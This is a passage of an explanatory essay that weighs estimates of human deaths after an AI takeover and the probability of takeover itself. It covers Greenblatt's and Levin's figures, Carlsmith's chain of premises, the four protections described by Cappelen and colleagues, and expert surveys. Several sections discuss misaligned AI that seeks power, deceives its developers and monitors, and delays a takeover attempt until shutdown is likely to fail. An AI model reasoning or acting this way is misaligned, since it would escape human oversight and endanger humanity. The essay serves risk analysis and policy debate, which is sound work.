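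Being useful would not save people either, once the AI could make better workers from the same matter. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and some people keep the remaining ones because they enjoy having them. Soares accepts that an AI would keep people if it enjoyed having them around, but he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

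Paul Christiano replied to the essay that Soares should ask how much the AI would gain. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. If so, burning every living thing would yield about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is trivial for an AI about to harvest the whole Sun. Christiano guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Guarding against a rival would also take few resources. Carl Shulman pointed out in the same discussion that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person without adding much to the resources needed to keep that person alive.

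Sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that very weak concern for them could be enough. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they barely care about. Christiano's examples include treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He knows of no plausible model of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would care less than this. He still put the probability of billions of deaths in a takeover at about 50 per cent, mainly because of conflict.

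Soares answered that the essay was only about a truly indifferent AI, and that he was not highly confident that people would be denied even a small future. Christiano accepts that a completely indifferent AI could kill everyone, so the two mainly disagree about whether a misaligned AI would be completely indifferent.

### What it would cost to spare people

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research examines what an AI would give up by keeping people alive and how likely it would be to do so. People need very little of the matter and energy that would be available to it. In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that all of present civilization needs about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources.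 That is about right for energy, since people use 20 terawatts and the Sun produces about 380 trillion terawatts.

Sparing people would set the AI back mainly by delaying its expansion. The universe is expanding, so every year some galaxies move beyond the reach of anything sent from Earth. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. Leaving Earth habitable might delay it by up to three years, though probably by less than one. If the reachable universe shrinks by roughly one part in 5 billion each year, the AI would lose one part in 60 billion of it in a month and 0.6 of a billionth in three years. Greenblatt's claim that leaving Earth habitable would reduce the AI's eventual resources by less than a billionth therefore holds even for the longest of these delays.

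Saving people takes fewer resources than saving the planet, so an AI that cared only slightly about people might save them but not the planet. It could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, then move people into them and finish ruining the planet. Greenblatt thinks it could also store people as digital copies using perhaps a trillionth of its resources, but he counts this as death if they would not accept it on reflection.

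Moving 8 billion people into shelters in a month would require a rate of about 3,000 per second. An AI with enormous industrial capacity might manage that. An AI in more of a hurry, or one that cared about the species and not about individuals, might save a few thousand people, enough to avoid extinction, and let the rest die.

### Whether an AI would pay

An AI might spare people because it cares about them, at least a little. Christiano argues that humans evolved without anyone trying to make them kind, yet they would use more than a millionth of their resources to satisfy the wishes of weaker creatures. Developers train AI systems to imitate humans and reward them for treating people well, so AI systems might acquire some kindness too. Humans are only one example, but they are evidence against the view that such kindness is extremely rare.

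In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI would have to care in exactly the right way. Its other preferences would distort its concern for people. A person who loves nature might want to remove the parasites from it, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit them. Or it might count nearly every life form as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. In several of their other examples, however, people survive. They might live in a small world that satisfies their spite as well as their love, or live under the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. The examples give good reason to fear permanent disempowerment but less reason to expect extinction.

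A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised what seems a more serious objection, which is that a billionth of the reachable universe is still a huge amount. Suppose the AI could reach G galaxies, sparing people would cost a share c of them, and h is the value it places on people's survival, measured in galaxies. If every galaxy is worth as much to it as the last, it spares people only when

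h > c × G.

If the AI had 10 billion galaxies and sparing people used one billionth of its resources, it would have to value human survival more than ten galaxies to spare them. If instead each doubling of its resources is worth the same to it, however rich it already is, its utility is the logarithm of G. It then spares people when h, measured on that scale, is greater than about c. A preference of two billionths would be enough, no matter how many galaxies there were.

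Greenblatt answers that he uses "slight caring" to mean a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, even after learning how large that share is in absolute terms. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Other readers doubted that a superintelligence would share this reluctance. Nobody has observed an AI making a choice on anything like this scale.

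The AI might also keep people alive as part of a trade. It might expect to meet aliens who would give it something in exchange for living humans, or it might engage in acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. Christiano suggests that people who kept control elsewhere in the universe might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that spare people. A victorious AI that suspected it was in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people too. But a trading partner might prefer a stored copy of humanity to a living population, and Soares thinks that most people would consider being copied this way to be death.

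*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues that self-interest could restrain an AI that gives human welfare no weight. In its basic model, the AI wants zinc that people own and can either buy or steal it. It buys the zinc if people can punish theft severely enough. If they can't, they may be able to move to a rival AI that takes less from them. A single AI that has trapped them still has a reason, if it is patient, to take only part of what they make, because ruining them would reduce what it could take later. Even an AI with no long-term stake in people can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so people might make it pay in advance by threatening to produce only enough to live on. The worst outcome therefore requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

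This argument works only while people are worth more to the AI than whatever could replace them. Suppose people on some land produce goods worth 100 a year and the AI takes 40. If robots could produce 1,000 on the same land, a patient AI would have more reason to remove the people than an impatient one. Thompson explains well why an AI might keep people alive while it needs their labour, but the argument gives little reason to expect it to spare them afterwards.

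### When slight concern would not suffice

Greenblatt concedes that an AI that cares slightly about people might still let its industry kill them if it is impatient, competes with other AIs, or makes a mistake. He puts the chance of such a failure at about 20 per cent.

By impatience he means, for instance, that the AI would lose much more than one part in a million of what it values if it had to wait a month. Even a slightly impatient AI would meet that threshold. If it valued everything 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about one part in 1,200 from a month's delay, over 800 times the threshold. Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs would gain less from a takeover and would be readier to make deals with people. That helps only if they are very impatient. At 1 per cent a year, taking five years to complete a takeover would reduce the AI's gain by only about 5 per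 cent, so it would still have a strong reason to attempt one. This exception seems more dangerous than Greenblatt suggests.

Competition can also make even a short delay put an AI far behind. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every week, and one pauses its growth for a month to build shelters. Its rival's industry will then be almost 20 times as large as its own. If the industries double only once a year, the rival's will be just 6 per cent larger. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to share the burden of sparing people, but they might also agree to divide everything among themselves and leave people nothing. Soares expects one AI to win too quickly for a long fight over resources. If he is right, this danger is smaller, although a sudden victory is otherwise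 the scenario people fear most.

The AI might also never get round to keeping people alive. Human organisations are bad at small tasks unrelated to their main work, and this might be such a task for an AI that was rebuilding the solar system. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible but unlikely, because the mistake would have to last through the whole expansion while billions of people did everything they could to attract the AI's attention.

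### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction if every human dies because of the takeover and within 300 years of it. His definition of death includes changing people against their will so drastically that they become quite different people.

For industrial expansion, he gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive is not enough. People are then safe from the expansion with a probability of 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 per cent. He also gives a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which reduces the chance that the motive is not enough from 20 to about 15 per cent. The chance that people are not safe is then about 28 per cent (1 − 0.85 × 0.85). Some AIs may not want to expand fast, so his final estimate is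 a 25 per cent chance that a large share of people die this way, including a 15 per cent chance of extinction.

The takeover itself could also kill people. A weak AI might need to kill many of them to win or keep power, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill more. But human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and an AI might want human allies for a while. An AI might also actively want people dead, or want to do something equally bad to them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, but training might leave an AI with strange preferences about humans because so much of the training involves them.

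| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, extinction included |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, extinction included |
| An active wish to harm | 4% | 8% chance that many people die, extinction included |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent. If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to extinction is slightly lower:

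1 − 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.225.

Greenblatt rounds the total to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects around 35 per cent of people to die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51,

or about half. The 35 per cent also fits his other figures. Leaving out extinction, expansion kills about 16 per cent of people on average and the takeover about 21 per cent. Together these come to 34 per cent if they are independent, and active harm adds a little more.

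The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are guesses. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort, and his figures have changed over time. In an earlier comment under Soares's essay, he put the chance that an AI kills everyone at one third (a 50 per cent chance that it kills more than 99 per cent of people, times two thirds). He later reduced the chance of more than 99 per cent dying to 20 per cent. In the discussion of the 2025 notes, he became more pessimistic about expansion again, giving it a 35 per cent chance of killing most people and about a 25 per cent chance of causing something like extinction. If the other figures stay the same, that raises the total chance of extinction from about 22 to 32 per cent.

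### Few deaths or almost everyone

Levin, who replied to Greenblatt, expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly all of them. Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that between 1 and 99 per cent of people die, and a 63 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent do. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these are not conditional on a takeover. If AI does take over, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

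Levin argues that people would fight rather than wait for the oceans to boil, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Their defences might also hold for a while and then suddenly collapse, as hospitals can keep deaths in a pandemic low until too many patients arrive. Levin compares the result to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are just violent enough to kill only some of the passengers.

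People are spread over a planet, however, unlike the passengers on an aircraft, who all suffer the same crash. A nuclear war or an engineered disease could kill billions and still leave survivors, so an AI too weak to kill everyone could easily cause the kind of partial disaster that Levin considers unlikely. Levin's argument is better for a strong AI that people can still threaten. If they could no longer threaten it, their resistance would give it little reason to kill them.

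Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh consequences carefully. AI systems that defy people today often seem to be hallucinating or acting out a malicious character, so a superintelligence might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so. This is a fair objection to relying on how little an AI would lose by sparing people. But an AI that did not weigh consequences carefully might also keep people alive for no good reason.

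### Which assumptions make the difference

The two views differ less about partial disasters than they seem to. Greenblatt's 35 per cent death rate is an average, and could represent a 35 per cent chance that almost everyone dies and a 65 per cent chance that almost nobody does. Another commenter, Linch, mostly agrees with MacAskill that humanity would usually survive disempowerment, but thinks a death rate below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent is more plausible than one of 35 per cent.

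What counts as a takeover matters more. Levin's 89 per cent is what one gets by counting only the outcomes in which more than 1 per cent of people die. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, the calculation is

(29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 = 0.89.

This treats every outcome with fewer deaths as no takeover. If 20 of the 63 percentage points were nearly bloodless takeovers, the same figures would give 33/57, or 58 per cent, not far from Greenblatt's half. MacAskill thinks most people would feel fairly content in most scenarios where AI disempowers them, so he would probably count many outcomes as nearly bloodless takeovers. He gives the human species a better than even chance of surviving past 2100 after disempowerment, perhaps 80 per cent or more.

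The other decisive assumption is how likely the AI is to have any motive to spare people. Without one, Greenblatt expects industrial expansion to kill everyone. The chance that the AI has no motive is 15 per cent on his figures, the same as his estimate of extinction from expansion. Suppose that trade gives people no protection, so that they depend entirely on the AI's own concern. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt put the chance of enough concern at about 35 per cent. If nothing else changes, the probability of extinction given takeover becomes

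1 − 0.35 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.68.

One sceptical reader put the combined chance of all the possible motives for sparing people, including trade with aliens, at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Even at 15 per cent, the same calculation gives an 86 per cent chance of extinction.

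## Putting probabilities on the outcomes

Estimates of the chance of extinction given an AI takeover run from about a quarter to nine tenths, but anyone judging the danger also needs the probability of the takeover itself. There have been no takeovers to count, so forecasters break the event into parts that they can judge more easily. Some multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster, while others multiply the chances that each protection against it fails. Both methods use the same rule. For three events A, B and C,

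P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the bar means "given". The rule is exact, so any error comes from the numbers that people put into it.

### Multiplying the steps to disaster

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimated the probability that each of the six premises of his argument would hold by 2070. The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with more power, and outperform the best people at some task that brings power, such as hacking or scientific research.

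| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
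| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that do not fit the chain exactly. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Shutdown matters most after misaligned AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage but before humanity loses power. Carlsmith estimates a 60 per cent chance that people would stop the process at that stage, because he expects failures to become more serious gradually. Each failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. These responses might not work if AI improved too quickly, or if using safe systems left cautious developers too far behind their rivals.

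Some of the inputs have aged. AI agents now break into companies' servers and do a growing share of AI research, and companies are racing to build better ones. Today's agents may not meet every part of Carlsmith's definition, but a 35 per cent chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070 is hard to defend. If people certainly can build them and certainly have strong incentives to, the product becomes

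0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.099,

or about 10 per cent. The remaining figures are still guesses from 2021, and the evidence on those has changed too.

Carlsmith has limited confidence in the result. When he used low and high estimates for every step, he got totals of about 1 and 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. He also suspects that detailed stories about the future are generally wrong, and that he worries more because most of his friends and colleagues do.

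Long chains can also bias an estimate downwards. It is hard to imagine fully that all the earlier steps have happened, so someone judging whether people would lose power may picture today's world instead of one where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so extra steps tend to lower the total. At 90 per cent each, three steps give 73 per cent and ten give 35. Carlsmith checked for this with a three-step version, which also came to about 5 per cent, but he had deliberately kept his figures consistent and was already used to the longer version. His total is also a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity.

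In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that the chain is about avoiding a catastrophe. He thinks people should ask how likely they are to reach a state where catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. Nate Soares has a similar concern, and his own answers to Carlsmith's questions put the probability of catastrophe above 77 per cent. The choice of question can change the estimate a lot. If lasting safety requires four things to go right, and each has an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have gone right, people have only a 41 per cent chance of achieving it. The other 59 per cent includes cases where people could go decades without either achieving lasting safety or suffering a catastrophe.

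### Multiplying the failures of four protections

Cappelen and colleagues start from survival. They describe four things that could protect humanity:

- **Technical limits:** scientific barriers prevent AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- **A ban:** people agree not to build such systems, and keep to the agreement.
- **Alignment:** powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
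- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that technical limits fail, times the chance that a ban fails given that they have, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people:

| Outlook | Technical limits fail | Ban fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | AI destroys humanity |
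|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Has most hope in alignment | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Has most hope in a ban | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

The paper's table lists the chance that each protection works, and its caption mistakenly multiplies those chances instead of the chances of failure, although the totals are correct. For a person who gives each protection a 5 to 25 per cent chance of working, the paper puts the chance of destruction at 24 to 81 per cent, but the correct range is 32 to 81. The paper also says that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. In fact, the pessimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does. The optimist puts survival at 99.99 per cent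 and the pessimist at 34.4 per cent, which differ by a factor of about three.

Moderate disagreements about each protection still become huge disagreements about the total. Even raising the moderate optimist's failure rates from 50 to 60 per cent doubles the total, to 13 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent. Suppose someone gives technical limits and a ban together an 80 per cent chance of working. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, that person must also be more than 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight would work if those failed. This is a useful challenge to optimists, but some could meet it. Narayanan and Kapoor might well be that confident in oversight, since they expect companies and regulators to keep AI from gaining much power.

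The method is hard to apply correctly because each figure has to assume that the earlier protections have failed. A system that deceives its developers during alignment tests would probably deceive its monitors too. If the chance that oversight fails once alignment has failed is 80 per cent instead of 50, the moderate optimist's total rises from 6.25 to 10 per cent. If technical limits are also certain to fail, it rises to 20 per cent. Even a 50 per cent chance that technical limits hold seems optimistic over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider.

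Two of the protections can also work against each other. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without a disaster to prompt a ban, development continues, and in 2040 a more capable system gets around the technology and destroys humanity. Christiano similarly worries about people being too good at stopping small failures. Cappelen and colleagues suggest using accidents and near misses to build support for a ban, but they do not recommend allowing disasters to happen. The breach of Hugging Face is a small test of this idea, and so far it has led to pauses and kill-switch bills but no ban.

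### Whether small risks add up

Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist. Cappelen and colleagues argue that this makes it an unlikely way to survive in the long run, because every safety method depends on something that can fail, such as a human reviewer or a shutdown switch. If the chance of disaster is r each year, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

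At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the total risk reaches 95 per cent after 3,000 years. Even at 0.01 per cent a year, it reaches 26 per cent. To keep the total under 5 per cent for that long, the yearly risk would have to stay below about one in 58,000.

Roman Yampolskiy made much the same argument in an interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed. He compares making AI permanently safe to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

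The formula assumes that the risk stays the same every year, but the total can be much lower if the risk falls. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year, the total never exceeds about 9.5 per cent. If it shrinks by only a hundredth each year, the total approaches 63 per cent, so safety has to improve quickly to keep the total low.

The formula also treats each year's risk as independent, but oversight may have a flaw that people have not found. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is sound and will never fail, and a 10 per cent chance that it has a flaw that causes disaster in 5 per cent of years. The risk in the first year is 0.5 per cent, but the total risk can never exceed 10 per cent, and every safe year is evidence that the oversight is sound. If the risk were instead 0.5 per cent every year, independent of earlier years, disaster within 3,000 years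 would be practically certain.

Cappelen and colleagues reasonably reply that the systems keep changing. If one generation of AI proves safe, developers build a more powerful one, and years of success with the old system are weak evidence about the new one. They grant that AI could help people improve safety, and that safety measures could stay ahead of AI's abilities most of the time. But they still expect periods when a new ability arrives before anyone can control it, and enough such periods could be fatal. Yann LeCun thinks that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. That may be true, but a countermeasure helps only if people survive long enough to develop it.

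The argument is therefore strong against the view that oversight will work forever while AI keeps getting more powerful. It is much weaker if people stop increasing AI's power, or if they build aligned systems that keep others safe. It is also of little use for estimating the risk over the next few decades. At 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk after 25 years is only about 2.5 per cent.

### A worked case with shutdown in it

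Neither method includes shutdown as a separate step, but the following example does, using illustrative numbers. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a misaligned AI attempts a takeover, and a 50 per cent chance that people then fail to shut it down. The probability of a takeover is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. Suppose also that extinction follows a takeover either 25 per cent of the time, which is Greenblatt's rounded estimate, or 90 per cent of the time, which is closer to the view of his most sceptical readers. Finally, suppose that slow disempowerment, in which no AI attempts a takeover, has a separate probability of 5 per cent.

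| Outcome | Shutdown fails 50%, extinction follows 25% | Shutdown fails 50%, extinction follows 90% | Shutdown fails 25%, extinction follows 25% | Shutdown fails 25%, extinction follows 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People stop the attempt, at whatever cost | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Takeover | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Takeover that ends in extinction | 2.5% | 9% | 1.25% | 4.5% |
| Takeover that leaves survivors | 7.5% | 1% | 3.75% | 0.5% |
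| Slow disempowerment | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Whether the AI would spare people changes the probability of extinction by a factor of 3.6 but does not change the probability of a takeover. The AI's motives therefore matter a great deal to someone who cares mainly about extinction, but little to someone who considers permanent disempowerment almost as bad.

Making shutdown more reliable helps on either view. Halving its failure rate halves the probability of every outcome that involves a takeover. It doesn't affect slow disempowerment, so the total probability of the two falls only from 15 to 10 per cent. People may also suffer great harm in some of the takeover attempts they stop.

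The probability of an attempt may depend on how well people can shut an AI down, because an AI that expects to lose has a reason to wait. Suppose better shutdown methods deter half of all attempts, mostly ones that would have failed. The probability of an attempt falls from 20 to 10 per cent, but 80 per cent of the remaining attempts succeed, up from 50 per cent. The probability of a takeover therefore falls from 10 to 8 per cent, even though shutdown fails more often when people try it. This makes the failure rate of shutdown misleading as the only measure of safety. Some of the improvement could also be temporary, because an AI that waits may make its attempt later, with a better chance of success.

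Other reasonable inputs give very different results. If the chance of an attempt is between 5 and 50 per cent, and the chance that shutdown fails is between 20 and 80 per cent, the probability of a takeover ranges from 1 to 40 per cent. The probability of extinction ranges from 0.25 to 36 per cent.

### What surveys and tournaments have found

In August 2020, 75 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations took part in a survey in which they assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among possible explanations. The median answers gave between 10 and 12.5 per cent to each of five scenarios: a single hostile superintelligence, the slow decline in Christiano's story, the breakdown caused by the influence-seeking systems he describes, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse. Scenarios not on the survey's list received 20 per cent.

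The median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI a total of 50 per cent. But respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one of them. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69 per cent had become less worried about a single hostile superintelligence since they entered the field. These answers are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate the AI agents that caused the incidents of 2026. They also cover only how the risk is divided among the scenarios, not its size.

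Four other projects asked about the size of the risk:

- In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate predictions.
- In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.
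- In February 2026, people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey. Of these, 59 agreed to share their answers.
- In May and June 2026, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public made the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They considered a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and one where it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

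| Respondents | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
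| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |

The tournament's organisers hoped that discussion and prizes would bring the experts and superforecasters closer together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not converge. Excluding seven answers of exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of estimates for human extinction caused by AI ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, but Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured discussion produced little agreement.

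*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well, so past accuracy doesn't show which group is right either. Forecasters who do well on such questions also may not be good at predicting extinction, because they can't practice predicting it.

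The 2023 survey had far more respondents, but only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part. Katja Grace, who led it, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the result, but it also means many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon".

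The summit's attendees had thought about the subject much more, but many had chosen their careers because they were already worried. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. One attendee put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

The 2026 panel is the most useful comparison because the same experts considered both slow and rapid progress. Their median estimates for 2050 and 2100 were about five times higher under rapid progress. For 2030, the estimate was more than twelve times higher, at 1 per cent compared with 0.08 per cent under slow progress. The slow scenario already looks doubtful, since AI agents do much more than assist at the companies that build them. But the rapid scenario also requires AI to match the best people at physical work by 2030, which is far from certain.

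The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The figure was 70 per cent for superforecasters and 35 per cent for the public. Many forecasters who expect AI to cause serious harm evidently also expect people to contain it.

### Why figures for "P(doom)" are hard to compare

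People often call such an estimate their "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Someone who accepted the first column of the worked case could therefore give a P(doom) of 2.5 per cent if it means extinction, 10 per cent if it means takeover, or 15 per cent if it means either takeover or slow disempowerment.

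The word "catastrophe" is no clearer. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. A catastrophe in that study could mean more than a million deaths, a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion, would meet the last threshold. These figures may be a good reason to act, but they are almost no help in estimating the probability of extinction.

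The estimates also have different deadlines. Carlsmith's stops at 2070, most of the forecasts stop at 2100, and Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead. Moving the deadline from 2050 to 2100 doubles the expert panel's estimate under rapid progress from 5 to 10 per cent.

Small changes in a question's wording can have large effects on the estimates. Grace and her colleagues randomly gave researchers different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5 per cent for the version about AI advances in general and 10 per cent for the version about people being unable to control AI. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more probable. Naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

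Reports of forecasts can also misstate what the forecasters were asked. The organisers of the expert panel presented in *Introducing LEAP* described one result as a probability of rapid AI progress, and corrected their report after a reader noticed the error. The experts had predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality in 2030. An expert could make that prediction and still think rapid progress very unlikely, or quite likely.

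The 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023 gave a median answer of 5 per cent but a mean of 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median of about 50 per cent on a similar question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such an event may already be worried. They also answered more than two years later and chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and their question added the word "unimpeded". Nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

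One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, who had collected many such estimates in a database, warned that most are not directly comparable. Their average would look precise but would not refer to any defined event.

### Whether policy should rely on such numbers

Critics think these surveys make guesses seem more authoritative than they are. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he calls the survey's questions "baseless speculation about human extinction". They do not specify how AI would cause extinction, what it would be able to do or when. Van Erven also fears that such speculation distracts from more urgent problems.

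How a survey raises the subject affects how important it seems. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers answered an open question about what worried them most. Their answers suggested that existential risk was not a widespread concern. This is consistent with the 2023 survey, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But the answers are a good reason not to describe the 5 per cent median as widespread alarm.

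Grace accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, but argues that people cannot make policy without guessing about the future, since a decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on how much good and harm they expect it to do. If officials refuse to use explicit estimates, they will rely on guesses that nobody has stated or examined. The survey also disproved the reassuring belief that nobody who works in AI takes existential risk seriously. Carlsmith gives numbers because a phrase such as "significant risk" can mean almost anything, while a probability for each step lets people find out where they disagree.

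How much the uncertainty matters depends on the policy. Take a cheap measure that would halve the risk of extinction. Even on the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, it would prevent

0.0019 × 8 billion, or about 15 million,

expected deaths. A government could therefore justify it without deciding whether the superforecasters or the AI experts were right, provided that it had good evidence that the measure would work. The same multiplication could justify almost any measure that someone merely claimed would help.

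A ten-year halt, by contrast, would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 7.5 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive, on the earlier, very generous assumption about how many lives advanced AI would save. Both tournament medians are below that, so even removing the whole risk would not be enough. For someone who thought extinction had a 77 per cent chance, removing a tenth of the risk would be enough. The answer therefore depends on which forecasters are right, and none of the surveys comes close to resolving that.

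Another problem with using a single P(doom) for policy is that the forecast may already assume a policy. Some members of the 2026 panel gave lower estimates because they expected smaller disasters to make governments act in time. If governments cited those estimates as a reason not to act, the estimates would no longer apply. Cappelen and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of doom separately for each safety strategy. For example, a government deciding whether to require tested shutdown systems needs to know how probable a takeover would be with and without them.
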